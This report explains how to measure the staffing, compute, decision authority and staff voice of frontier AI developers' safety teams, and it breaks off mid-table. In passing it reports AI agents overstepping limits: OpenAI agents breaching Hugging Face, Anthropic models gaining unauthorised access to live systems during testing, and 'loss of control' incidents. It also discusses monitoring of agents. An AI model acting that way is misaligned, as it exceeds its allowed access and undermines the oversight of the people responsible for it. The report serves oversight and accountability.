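# Resourcing and Staff Voice in AI Developers' Safety Teams, and How to Measure Them

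## What AI safety teams do, and the four conditions to be measured

An AI safety team is a group of employees whose main job is to find, reduce or advise on dangers from the AI systems their company builds. These dangers range from models that could help a user build a weapon to models that might act against the people running them. Large frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) such as OpenAI and Anthropic have several such teams. Because the company hires and pays the people who examine its systems and decides what to do with their advice, outsiders have reason to ask how well it equips them and how much it listens to them.

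Safety teams' work follows the stages of a model's development and use. A developer first trains the model on a very large amount of text and other data, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Employees often use the model internally before customers do. Testers look for dangers, managers decide whether to release it, and monitoring continues for as long as the model is in service.

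| Kind of team | What its members do | Where they enter |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Develop training methods that make a model do what its developers intend, and tests that reveal when it does not | Before and during training, and again during internal use |
| Interpretability research | Study a model's internal computations to explain its behaviour | Alongside training, and when a test result needs explaining |
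| Dangerous-capability testing | Measure whether a model could help with, say, a biological weapon or a cyberattack | During training and before the release decision |
| Safeguards against misuse | Build filters and refusals, and watch for users who get round them | Shortly before release and throughout service |
| Security | Protect the model from theft and keep models under test contained | From the start of training onwards |
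| Policy | Write the company's risk rules and deal with governments | Before training, when the company sets its limits, and at the release decision |

Real companies divide the work less neatly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on safety, asked developers to list their technical safety teams. OpenAI named two branches with eight subteams and projects between them. Anthropic named four groups "and more". Z.ai, a Chinese developer, named a single Safety Center and was the only company to give a staff count (ten or more). The index also asked companies to separate immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting a model to break its rules, from forward-looking research. Assessors should keep that separation, because launch dates put direct pressure on product-safety staff, while a company can under-resource long-range research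 for years before anyone notices.

When a safety team gets involved also matters. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that, in limited internal use, failed in ways the company's earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of whole runs and then restored limited access. A safety team that saw the model only at the release decision would have come too late. The Future of Life Institute accordingly advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before broad internal use.

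Team names are a poor guide to any of this. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, the team that assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied it. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for subjects such as biology and cyber. The argument for spreading the work this way is that it puts the analysis next to the engineering, whereas a central team's warnings can end up filed and not acted on. The argument against is that no single team sees all the risks, and outsiders no longer know whom to hold responsible.

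Reporting lines also don't settle whether safety staff can still change a decision. In July, OpenAI's chief research officer put the safety teams under a new vice-president of research and safety, The Next Web reported. Google is moving a 90-person AI responsibility team out of its DeepMind laboratory and into global affairs, which has raised fears for the team's access and independence, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. OpenAI's change brought safety staff closer to the researchers, while Google's moves some of its staff further away. An assessor has to look at the staff's roles and at what happens to their advice.

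### The four conditions

**Resourcing** means the people, money, computing power and time that a company gives to safety work. Headcount is the most visible part, but it doesn't measure the rest. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that OpenAI also runs a 20% compute overhead on safety monitoring.

**Authority with influence** combines two measures because either alone can mislead an assessor. Authority is the formal right under company rules to decide, delay or block. Influence is how often a safety team's advice changes what the company does, whatever its formal authority. The Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group (an override is a decision by management to proceed against a safety team's recommendation). It also found it unclear which internal body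 at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. Both points concern authority and don't show how much influence a team has. Management could still follow every recommendation from a group it may override, and a group with a written veto could be too timid ever to use it.

**Voice** means staff raising concerns or objections with people who can act on them. Unlike influence, it belongs to the individual, such as a tester who thinks her team's official advice is wrong or that her manager left something out. Measuring voice includes tracking what happens to people after they speak up. Retaliation is dismissal, demotion, exclusion or any other harm to someone because they raised a concern, and it can happen even when the written policy is good. The Future of Life Institute gave Meta reasonable marks for its whistleblowing policy but said the company had undermined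 it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

**Working conditions** are workload, pace, support, job security and strain, as staff experience them. The definition includes staff experience because only staff can report strain, even if a manager can count their hours. The Financial Times found that repeated reorganisations had frustrated OpenAI's staff, which an organisation chart could not have shown.

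A good figure for one condition is no substitute for measuring another. Suppose Company A employs 100 safety staff with ample computing power. In one year they advise against a release twenty times, and management goes ahead nineteen times. Company B employs 5 safety staff, and its rules let them stop any release. A rater who had only the headcounts would put A far ahead, but B's staff are the ones who can keep a model with a known danger off the market.

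But B's five staff can use their veto only against problems they find. Suppose B's new model needs tests in eight areas and they can finish only three before the launch date. The veto then has no practical effect in the other areas. Suppose also that one of the five suspects a fault in a completed test but keeps quiet, because managers dropped a colleague from the launch meetings after he raised a similar doubt, and that all five have worked weekends since the spring and two are looking for other jobs. B's headcount and written rules would be unchanged, but most of the protection would be gone. Averaging the four scores would hide this, so an assessor should report them separately.

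The example slightly overstates the importance of vetoes. Much alignment and interpretability research never produces a recommendation about a release. It has influence when engineers adopt its methods, so an assessor has to measure those teams' influence by counting adoptions rather than blocked launches.

### Structure, process and outcome

Medicine had to judge the quality of organisations' work long before AI companies existed. *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (Donabedian, 2005; first published in 1966) distinguishes three things one can assess. Structure is the setting of care, including equipment, staff qualifications, organisation and money. Process is the care itself, judged by whether practitioners applied what is known to be good practice. Outcome is whether the patient recovered, regained function or survived.

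For a safety team, structure includes headcount, compute, reporting lines and written powers. Process includes whether the testers finished before the release and whether anyone answered their objections. Outcome is whether harm occurs. Resourcing and authority therefore belong to structure, and influence belongs to process. Voice belongs to both, since it requires a reporting channel and also requires that someone uses it and gets a reply. Strain is harder to classify because it is an outcome for the employee but only an intermediate step in its effect on the model's safety. Donabedian allowed for such cases, describing a chain of means and intermediate ends more than a set of separate categories.

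He also called outcomes "the ultimate validators" of care, which makes his reservations about them worth taking seriously. Outcomes have many causes besides the care, they may take decades to appear, and even when they reveal a problem in the aggregate, they do not show where it is.

The rarity of severe harm from AI is a further difficulty. Suppose one developer runs a 1-in-100 chance of catastrophe at each release, and a more careful rival runs 1 in 1,000. After 12 releases, the first developer still has an 89% chance of a clean record, and the rival has 99%. An assessor who sees two clean records therefore learns almost nothing about which developer is more careful. Twelve releases is a realistic number. David Robinson, who left OpenAI and then criticised its culture in an essay, oversaw safety reports for 12 frontier launches in his three and a half years there, according to The Indian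 Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. To show with 95% confidence that the risk per release is below 1 in 100, an assessor would need 299 consecutive releases without a catastrophe. At Robinson's pace that would take about 87 years, and the calculation assumes that every model carries the same risk, which is hard to believe when each is more capable than the last.

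Smaller incidents are more frequent, and an assessor should count them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, in suing OpenAI, cited 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", including one in which OpenAI's agents breached the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. An assessor should interpret such counts carefully, because a company that monitors its models better will also find more incidents. The attorney general blames an internal culture that puts growth before safety, but counting incidents can't settle that claim because it is about structure and process.

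This pushes the assessor towards measuring structure and process directly. But Donabedian warned that the link from structure to process or outcome is often not well established. A company could have a large safety team and a good rulebook without being any safer. Whether the four conditions predict safety outcomes therefore has to be tested, and for now most of the data on this come from older industries.

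### Who measures, and what each can see

Management can see the most, including the payroll, the allocation of computing power, the minutes and any records kept of overrides. It has trouble measuring voice, because employees who fear their managers are unlikely to tell them so. A board member sees what management shows the board, but can ask for more, including a list of overrides and a meeting with the head of safety without the chief executive present. An auditor can see only what the engagement contract allows.

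A regulator with the statutory power to demand documents also needs staff to read them. The US government's evaluator of AI models has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, has no permanent leader, and has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials would talk about it only anonymously, to protect staff still there. An assessor could fairly ask the evaluator the same questions about resourcing and staff voice.

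Outside raters mostly work from public documents and what companies choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute received survey answers from five of the nine companies it rated. Some outsiders now get more access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of November 2026, names four organisations that will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site, a real improvement on the six days that investigators of the Hugging Face breach had there, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out.

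These assessors can see much more of the technology than of the team. OpenAI lists source code, training data, monitoring systems and talks with the researchers responsible among the resources available to them, but does not mention staffing records or overruled advice. The terms for one assessor, Apollo Research, affect staff voice most. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule is most likely to deter employees who have complaints about OpenAI. Under a clause quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also may not publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo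 may say when OpenAI has declined to attest. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

A job applicant's only sources are advertisements, interviews and former staff, but she has some leverage. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that companies fear bad conduct will make it harder to keep and hire the people they need. If he is right, a sought-after candidate can ask when management last overruled the team and expect an answer, though it will come from someone trying to recruit her.

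### The order of the task

An assessor should first count staff, money and compute, because later figures such as departures per head can't be interpreted until it is clear which people they cover. The assessor then examines the safety team's authority, first in the written rules and then in records of how management responded to the team's advice. The next step is to test whether staff can object without harm, and to track workload, strain and departures over time. The staff survey should come after this, when the assessor knows whom to ask and which answers the records could contradict. Before giving the results any weight, the assessor checks the evidence on how closely similar measures have correlated with deaths and accidents in hospitals and other hazardous workplaces. Finally, someone whose access and pay do not depend on the results verifies them.

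## Counting safety staff, money and compute, and judging whether they suffice

Before counting a company's safety staff, an assessor has to decide which roles to include, what total to divide them by, which date to use and whose records to trust. The first two decisions can change the result severalfold. For example, a hypothetical developer might have 2,000 employees, of whom 900 are technical staff (researchers and engineers). If 60 people do alignment research or test models for dangers, they make up 3% of all staff, or 6.7% of technical staff. Also counting 200 people in security and content safety would raise the share of all staff to 13%, and the company could truthfully publish any of these figures.

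The developer could accurately divide the 260 by the 900 and report 29% only if all 260 hold technical posts, because everyone in the numerator must also be in the denominator. Content safety may well include reviewers and policy writers in non-technical posts.

### Making the count

The simplest way to handle roles is to give each kind of team its own line, so that readers can decide whether to include security in the total. The count lists each person under their main team only and uses full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time posts count as one. Contractors and fellows on short contracts need a separate line, because the company can lose them all within months without dismissing anyone.

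Technical staff is usually a better denominator than total workforce, because sales hiring distorts the total. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that sales and related jobs had grown from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open roles in a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. If the invented developer hires 500 salespeople, its 60 safety staff fall from 3% to 2.4% of the workforce, even though nobody has left and the testing hasn't changed. Their share of technical staff stays at 6.7%. But companies decide for themselves who is "technical", and outsiders can check total workforce more easily, so both shares are worth reporting.

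Payroll is the best source for an assessor inside the company, but it doesn't show what each person works on. Many developers give researchers and engineers the same title, "member of technical staff", so the assessor has to go through the list with team leaders and then check their answers with a few of the people listed. The date of the count matters most when staff have just moved between teams.

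Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted at the end of August 2026, discusses a run of security incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during testing. In response, Anthropic "is seconding" 150 product engineers to focus primarily on security, according to ITPro's report on the post, *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the company had temporarily redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy during an earlier push.

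An assessor relying on the first wording might add 150 people to the security line, but the second gives reason to add far fewer. Reliability work mostly keeps a service running, and privacy work protects customers' data, so neither is mainly about dangers from the AI itself. If the engineers moved for three months and spent half their time on security, they supplied about 19 FTEs over the year, but a count taken on one day in the middle of the push would have shown 150. Such staff are a real addition, and they belong on a separate line with a start date, an end date and the work they did.

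### What outsiders have counted

Developers seldom publish how many staff or how much money and compute they devote to safety. They declined to give staff numbers for Olson's (2026) column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, so Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to count from outside. The column, which Mint also ran as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reports that 373 people worked full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4% of the four companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000.

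Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and deliberately used a broad definition of safety staff. It included people with generic titles, fellows on temporary contracts, outsiders paid for reporting flaws through bug bounties, and staff who keep the systems secure or protect users' mental health. This definition is closer to the one behind the invented developer's 13% than the one behind its 3%, which makes the 3.4% look even lower. But the method misses anyone whose public profile doesn't mention safety. Anthropic said the estimate of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" the number whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called their estimates too low. None of the three supplied a better figure, and xAI did not reply.

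The Future of Life Institute asked the companies directly for the size of their safety teams, but only Z.ai gave a number in 2026. The survey form sensibly asks for technical FTEs on teams focused primarily on technical safety research, with each person counted once under a primary team. Meta named two teams without giving their sizes, and the published table shows no answer from Google DeepMind. In the 2025 survey, xAI reported three people on safety engineering and one on product safety, while Z.ai, then called Zhipu, refused to give a number, citing confidentiality. xAI did not return the 2026 survey. Because xAI and Z.ai each gave a figure in only one of the two surveys, an assessor can't tell whether either team grew.

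A third set of figures comes from a forum post, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which estimates how many people work on AI safety anywhere. Its author looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published research, then made what he called an intuitive guess for each organisation.

| Developer | Safety staff | Source | Who is included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 119 | Mint, 2026 | Anyone found doing safety-related work, broadly defined |
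| Anthropic | 40 | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | Teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | Same; 10 more in governance |
| OpenAI | 15 | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | Same; 10 more in governance |
| Meta | 5 | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | Its superintelligence alignment and safety team |
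| xAI | 4 | Company's answer to the Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Technical FTEs, including one on product safety |
| Z.ai | 10+ | Company's answer to the Future of Life Institute, 2026 | Technical FTEs, described as product safety |

Anthropic's two figures define safety staff so differently that nobody can say how much of the apparent tripling in a year is growth, if any. The lower figures in the table are probably too low even by their own definitions. One commenter put Google DeepMind's safety team at 40 or more. Another noticed that the author kept revising his figures for past years upwards, and suggested that he was still undercounting by 50% to 100%. The author accepted that he could be underestimating the big developers and had missed staff who work on safety only some of the time.

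*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the whole field had about 600 technical and 500 non-technical full-time-equivalent staff in 2025. The non-technical figure may be too high. In a comment on the post, an employee of a Cambridge research centre listed with 25 people guessed that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned the governance of very advanced AI. The field estimate gives a sense of scale, but it can't be used to judge whether a particular company has enough technical safety researchers. A developer that hired 50 experienced ones would be taking about one in twelve of the estimated total.

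Job advertisements are easier to count, because companies publish them. Denain and Hutcheson found that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in early March 2026, but they had no separate category for safety. An assessor could count the safety roles by rereading the advertisements, since Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of both companies' postings. Even then, advertisements show the posts a company wants to fill, not the staff it has. Denain and Hutcheson note that a team with 20 open roles may be large and growing or may not exist yet, and that a single listing can lead to ten hires or none. Safety vacancies could also be to replace staff who have just resigned.

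Counting publications is less useful. Developers withhold most research that would help competitors build better models, but they have less reason to withhold safety papers, so safety's share of a company's publications probably overstates its share of the work. The error also varies between companies. A laboratory that publishes a lot of biology or physics will appear to neglect safety even if its language-model teams do as much safety work as any other company's. A count of titles also gives a two-page blog post the same weight as a project that took eight people a year.

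### Money and computing power

Salaries are a small cost to the largest developers. OpenAI was offering a researcher on biological and chemical risks a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026). Twelve such people at the middle of the range would cost $4.4 million a year in base pay. By Epoch AI's estimate, Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is about $4.5 million an hour. Shares and bonuses would raise the cost of the twelve, possibly by a lot, and the comparison uses one company's pay and another's spending. Even so, a leading developer without enough testers can very likely afford to hire more. The limit is more likely to be a shortage of qualified people or a decision by management. An assessor can often tell which by asking how many safety posts have funding and how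 long they have been empty.

Money that goes to outsiders should be counted separately from what a developer spends on its own safety teams. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI cited a $25 billion commitment by the OpenAI Foundation, its non-profit, to health research and technical solutions for "AI resilience". The foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion of it within twelve months of March 2026. Part of this will support independent testing and safety research, which may do a great deal of good, but it doesn't give OpenAI's own testers more staff or time.

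Computing power is harder to assess because companies express it as a percentage and often leave the base unclear. In 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured to date, over four years. People later shortened this to "20% of OpenAI's compute", which is a much bigger promise. Suppose a company holds 100 units of compute when it makes such a pledge and its holdings triple every year, roughly the rate at which Epoch AI finds OpenAI's compute spending to be growing. After three years it has 2,700 units. A fifth of the original stock is 20 units, or 0.7% of the new total, while a fifth of the new total is 540 units. The original wording also left unclear whether the team would receive 20 units every year or 5 units a year for four years.

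Fortune reported in 2024, citing people who knew the team's work, that OpenAI had never come close to providing the 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more. OpenAI dissolved the team within a year of announcing it. OpenAI had not published the total from which the 20% was calculated or regularly reported how much the team used, so outsiders could not have noticed the shortfall while the team existed.

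More recent percentages measure the compute used to monitor models at work. Anthropic puts between 6% and 12% of its computing resources, depending on the task, into safety monitoring, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*. OpenAI's 20% overhead is also for monitoring. Monitoring matters, but a company could use a fifth of its compute for it and still leave its alignment researchers short of chips. A company that wanted a large safety percentage could also count much of its ordinary training as immediate product safety, because the Future of Life Institute's form lists reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard step in making a chatbot follow instructions, as an example of that category.

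An assessor inside the company can avoid most of these arguments by looking at the safety teams' requests for compute. The record of each request should show how much the team asked for, how much it got and how many days it waited. Safety teams might receive 90% of what they request but wait three weeks for it while product teams wait two days, and the percentage alone would not show that delay. Teams also stop asking for what they expect managers to refuse, so it helps to ask researchers which experiments they never proposed.

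### Comparing staff with the work

To judge whether a testing team is big enough, an assessor has to estimate the work and compare it with the time available. A company with 3% of its staff in safety may have enough people if it releases one modest model a year, while another with 10% may have too few if it releases a powerful one every month.

Suppose a developer plans six releases a year and each needs 400 person-days of testing, for a total of 2,400. The team has 12 testers, who each work 200 days a year after holidays, illness and training. Meetings, incident response and requests from other teams take 30% of that time, which leaves each tester 140 days for testing. Together they supply 1,680 person-days, or 70% of the need. To close the gap, the company could employ 18 testers or cut the releases to four. Freeing the existing testers from some of their other duties would narrow the gap,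 but closing it this way would mean freeing them from all of those duties, and no team can run without meetings or incident response.

The result depends heavily on the estimate of 400 days a release, which is the easiest number to get wrong. If the assessor takes it from last year's timesheets, the team will appear to have had exactly enough staff, because the timesheets record only the tests it managed to run. It is better to start with the company's own risk rules. The assessor lists every danger the company must test for under those rules, asks how many days a competent test of each one takes, and marks the tests the team shortened or skipped. Testers have an interest in a high estimate and product managers in a low one, so someone from another company or a government institute should check a few of the items. It also helps to show how much the result changes with the estimate. If a release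 needs 300 days of testing, the team covers 93% of the need, but if it needs 500, the team covers 56%.

This method doesn't work for alignment research, because nobody knows how much research would be enough. In the comments on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the author compared the field with other scientific efforts and found that he could arrive at almost any number, from one person for Newton's law of gravitation to about 400,000 for the Apollo programme. His more moderate comparisons, such as roughly 3,000 researchers for the human genome project, came from a chatbot's web search, and whoever is making the argument still has to choose which comparison to use. An assessor can only compare a research team's staff with the company's commitments. If the company has said it will have a particular safeguard ready before its models reach some level of ability, she can ask how many people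 are working on it and whether they expect to finish in time.

### Minimum staffing in other fields

In some industries, the government sets minimum staffing levels. California requires its hospitals to have at least one licensed nurse for every two patients in intensive care and one for every five on general medical and surgical wards, and to add nurses when patients are sicker. Research has linked nurse staffing to patients' deaths. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally requires a site with one reactor to have two senior operators and two other licensed operators on each shift while the reactor is running, and one of each while it is shut down.

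Both rules use a unit that an inspector can count quickly, such as a patient or a running reactor. Testing has no unit that simple, although counting each danger to be tested in each release comes fairly close. There also isn't enough data to say what the ratio should be. A regulator who fixed one today would be guessing, and companies might then treat meeting it as all they needed to do.

A more practical rule would require each developer to write down, before work on a release begins, the smallest team it considers safe for each area of testing, and to delay the release if it can't supply that team. An assessor could check afterwards whether the team was in place. The developer might set its minimum too low, but the minimum would be in writing and its testers could object. As with the Californian rule, the minimum would need to rise with the difficulty of the case, since a model that can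 run for days without supervision takes longer to test than one that answers questions.

### Time before release

A team with enough staff over the year can still run out of time before a launch. Little is public about how long developers give their own testers. The Future of Life Institute asked companies about the longest period any external evaluator had continuous access to a model before its release. OpenAI and one other company chose "more than two weeks" rather than "more than three weeks", which implies that their longest period was between two and three weeks. Other evaluators may have had less time.

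Suppose the invented team of 12 also has three weeks, or 15 working days, to test each finished model. Even if the testers drop all other work, they can supply only 180 of the 400 person-days the release needs. Finishing in three weeks would take 27 testers. The full-year calculation, in which the team covered 70% of the need, does not show this shortfall. Hiring six more testers would raise the total for the launch to 270 person-days, still short of the 400 needed. Giving the original 12 the model about four weeks earlier would let them finish without new hires.

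Developers can save some time by testing unfinished versions. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had run its evaluations on an earlier version of its flagship model and then confirmed the automated results on the final one. This is reasonable when the versions differ little, but it is a poor substitute for testing the final version when a danger appears only after the last round of training, or when a test depends on human experts and nobody repeats it. The assessor should therefore record which version each test used.

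The number of days also means little unless the conditions of access are known. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both told the Future of Life Institute that they capped how much outside evaluators could use the model, though the caps were higher than those for ordinary customers. Two weeks under a tight cap may allow less testing than one week without a cap. OpenAI also said that external safety tests had finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company, so even a long test could have come too late.

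### Two objections to headcount

Besides disputing the estimate of 119, Anthropic told Mint that safety was embedded across its key teams and "not siloed into one function". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* likewise argues that many of the company's safety goals need large efforts across many departments. This argument has considerable merit. An engineer who limits what a model can do inside a customer's system may prevent more harm than another researcher would, and a company would gain nothing by moving her into a safety team to raise its safety headcount.

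Even when safety work is spread across a company, managers can estimate the hours. If 300 product engineers each spend a tenth of their time on safety, they supply 30 FTEs, and the company can publish that figure beside the number of dedicated staff. A company that says its true figure is higher but declines to give one hasn't answered the criticism. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose tracking how researchers divide their time for a related purpose. Companies should report dedicated and part-time safety staff separately because part-time safety work is easier to cut. When a launch is late, an engineer's manager will want her on the product and can easily take back her safety hours.

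The other objection is that AI systems now do much of the research, so counting people measures the wrong thing. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic experiment in which nine copies of its Claude model worked on an open-ended safety research problem, proposing ideas and running experiments over 800 cumulative hours. They recovered 97% of the task's performance gap, while two human researchers recovered 23% in a week. The computing cost about $18,000. A week's base pay for two researchers at the middle of OpenAI's salary range is about $14,000, so the copies recovered about four times as much of the gap for a similar sum.

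If results like this hold up more widely, a team of ten with plenty of compute could do more research than a team of fifty without it, and an assessor who looked only at the payroll would rank them in the wrong order. But this was one experiment, published by the company that sells the model, on a problem where progress had a clear score. Much safety work has no such score. People have to judge whether a test measures the right danger, or whether an odd result comes from a fault in the test or in the model, and this work grows as models produce more research. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Both The Decoder and The Next Web draw on the company's own account, *When AI builds itself*.

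AI agents also add to what safety staff have to watch. Anthropic says it has roughly 30,000 of them doing research and engineering at any given time, Scripps News reports. If the outside estimate of 119 safety staff were still right, there would be about 250 agents for each staff member. Other employees and automatic monitors share the job, so this ratio doesn't measure actual workload, but it does suggest that automation changes what safety staff are needed for more than it removes the need for them.

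The same tools also speed up the teams that make models more capable. Chan and colleagues ask whether automation accelerates that work more than it accelerates safety research, and whether people can still oversee research that moves so much faster. They suggest measuring the capital share of research spending, meaning the part that goes to things such as computing power rather than wages. The assessor can record the compute that a safety team's agents use alongside the team's FTEs, and do the same for the rest of the company's research. She should also record how many results await human review at the end of each month. If that backlog grows while headcount stays the same, the company is producing more safety research than its staff can check.

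## Finding out what a safety team can decide

A safety team's staff and compute determine how much it can find out, but whether its findings change anything depends on who has the right to decide. An assessor can establish this in five steps: read the company's written rules, draw the reporting line, find out who sets the team's budget and pay, list everyone who can override the team, and compare the results with a log of real decisions. The first four steps show what authority the team has, and the last shows how much it influences decisions.

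Large developers usually have something in writing, partly because the EU's code of practice asks them to allocate responsibility for risk. The verbs in these documents matter because a body that must approve a release can stop it by withholding approval, while a body that reviews or advises can't. The assessor notes who proposes each decision, who must agree, and whether the launch goes ahead if nobody answers in time. She does this separately for research, internal deployment and external deployment, because a team that can block a public release may have no say over a training run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides the company's safeguards into the same three stages.

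The reporting line should run from the testers up to the first manager responsible for both safety and progress on the models. At OpenAI that manager has been close to the testers since the July reorganisation, which put safety under Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* reports the chief research officer's argument that the merger would give safety engineers a say much earlier in development and launch decisions. He may well be right, but one manager can now settle a conflict between a research deadline and a safety test before it reaches any formal body, and a log of formal decisions would not show the conflict.

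Budget and pay matter because whoever controls them can punish a team without overriding its decisions. The assessor should ask who approves the team's hiring and compute, who decides its members' bonuses and promotions, whether any bonus depends on a launch date, and what happens to people after they leave a safety post. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, said that leadership of the company's Safety Advisory Group rotates in one-year terms to balance continuity with fresh perspectives. But a leader who expects to work for a product executive after the term ends has a reason to avoid annoying that executive.

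### The rules at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends what safeguards a model needs. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group may recommend anything from approving a deployment to further tests or stronger protections. But the *Preparedness Framework* states that "OpenAI Leadership can approve or reject these recommendations". The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove leadership's power to override the group.

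An assessor who read only OpenAI's framework would miss the strongest veto in the company. The company's October 2025 restructuring gave the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of OpenAI's non-profit, the power to require safeguards and halt releases. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not updated the framework since April 2025, so the framework doesn't mention this power. The committee appears to use the power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more information had delayed models "many other times", and that it had met no pushback.

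The same critics give reasons to doubt the committee's independence. Its members are part-time, and there is no public evidence that it has its own staff. Every non-profit director except Kolter also sits on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee. The committee's approval right covers "safety and security" decisions, but OpenAI has not published the contract or explained how it interprets those words.

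OpenAI published a second rulebook, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, and says that the two documents together describe its practices. Not For Private Gain objects that the newer one is weaker. It omits the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging whether safeguards are sufficient, and it is the one OpenAI can be penalised for breaching in California. An assessor should therefore record which document contains each decision right she finds.

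At Anthropic the central post is the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the company's risk policy. Under the 2025 policy, this officer approved training and deployment decisions and, together with the chief executive, made the final judgment about a model's capabilities. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. An assessor therefore has to judge each decision by the version in force when it was made.

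The rewrite added a check. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a decision to proceed that rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the risk Anthropic adds to what other developers already create. The Trust's members have no financial interest in Anthropic. According to a 2023 description quoted in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it had five trustees and was to elect a majority of the board within four years. An assessor should check how many current directors the Trust chose. She should also ask who decides whether a case requires this approval, because if executives decide, they control when the check applies.

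Google DeepMind has several bodies with overlapping duties. Its Launch Review forum "approves model releases", according to Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026), and its AGI Futures Council brings together Google's senior managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet. The Responsibility and Safety Council evaluates research and projects, and Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* names the laboratory's chief operating officer as one of its two chairs. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* reports that an "appropriate corporate governance body" must approve a safety case before general release. A safety case is a structured argument that severe risks are acceptably low. The April 2026 version of the framework added a governance section, which the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls thin.

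The Future of Life Institute could not tell who at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives. It advised the company to establish clear decision-making authority, an executive risk officer and an independent audit. Someone there may already have that power, and an assessor inside the company could find out by asking who votes in the Launch Review forum, whom those people report to, and whether the chief executive can overturn their decision. At xAI, the institute did not even find a procedure connecting a dangerous test result to a decision about deployment.

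### The bank risk-management index

Banks had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis. They employed risk managers to restrain traders whose bonuses rewarded risk, but outsiders couldn't tell which risk managers had any power. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012; journal version 2013) built an index to measure that power. Of the 100 largest US bank holding companies at the end of 2007, it covers the 72 that were publicly listed, which held 78% of the banking system's assets. It uses six facts about each bank for each year from 1994 to 2009, taken from annual reports and other filings. The last column of the table adapts each fact to an AI developer.

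| Component of the index | Average in the sample | Item for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Bank has a chief risk officer whose only job is managing risk across the whole bank | 81% of bank-years | One named person answers for AI risk across all models and has no research or product targets |
| Risk officer is an executive officer | 40% | That person is an executive and attends the meeting that decides on releases |
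| Risk officer is among the five highest-paid executives | 21% | That person's pay ranks with that of the heads of research and product |
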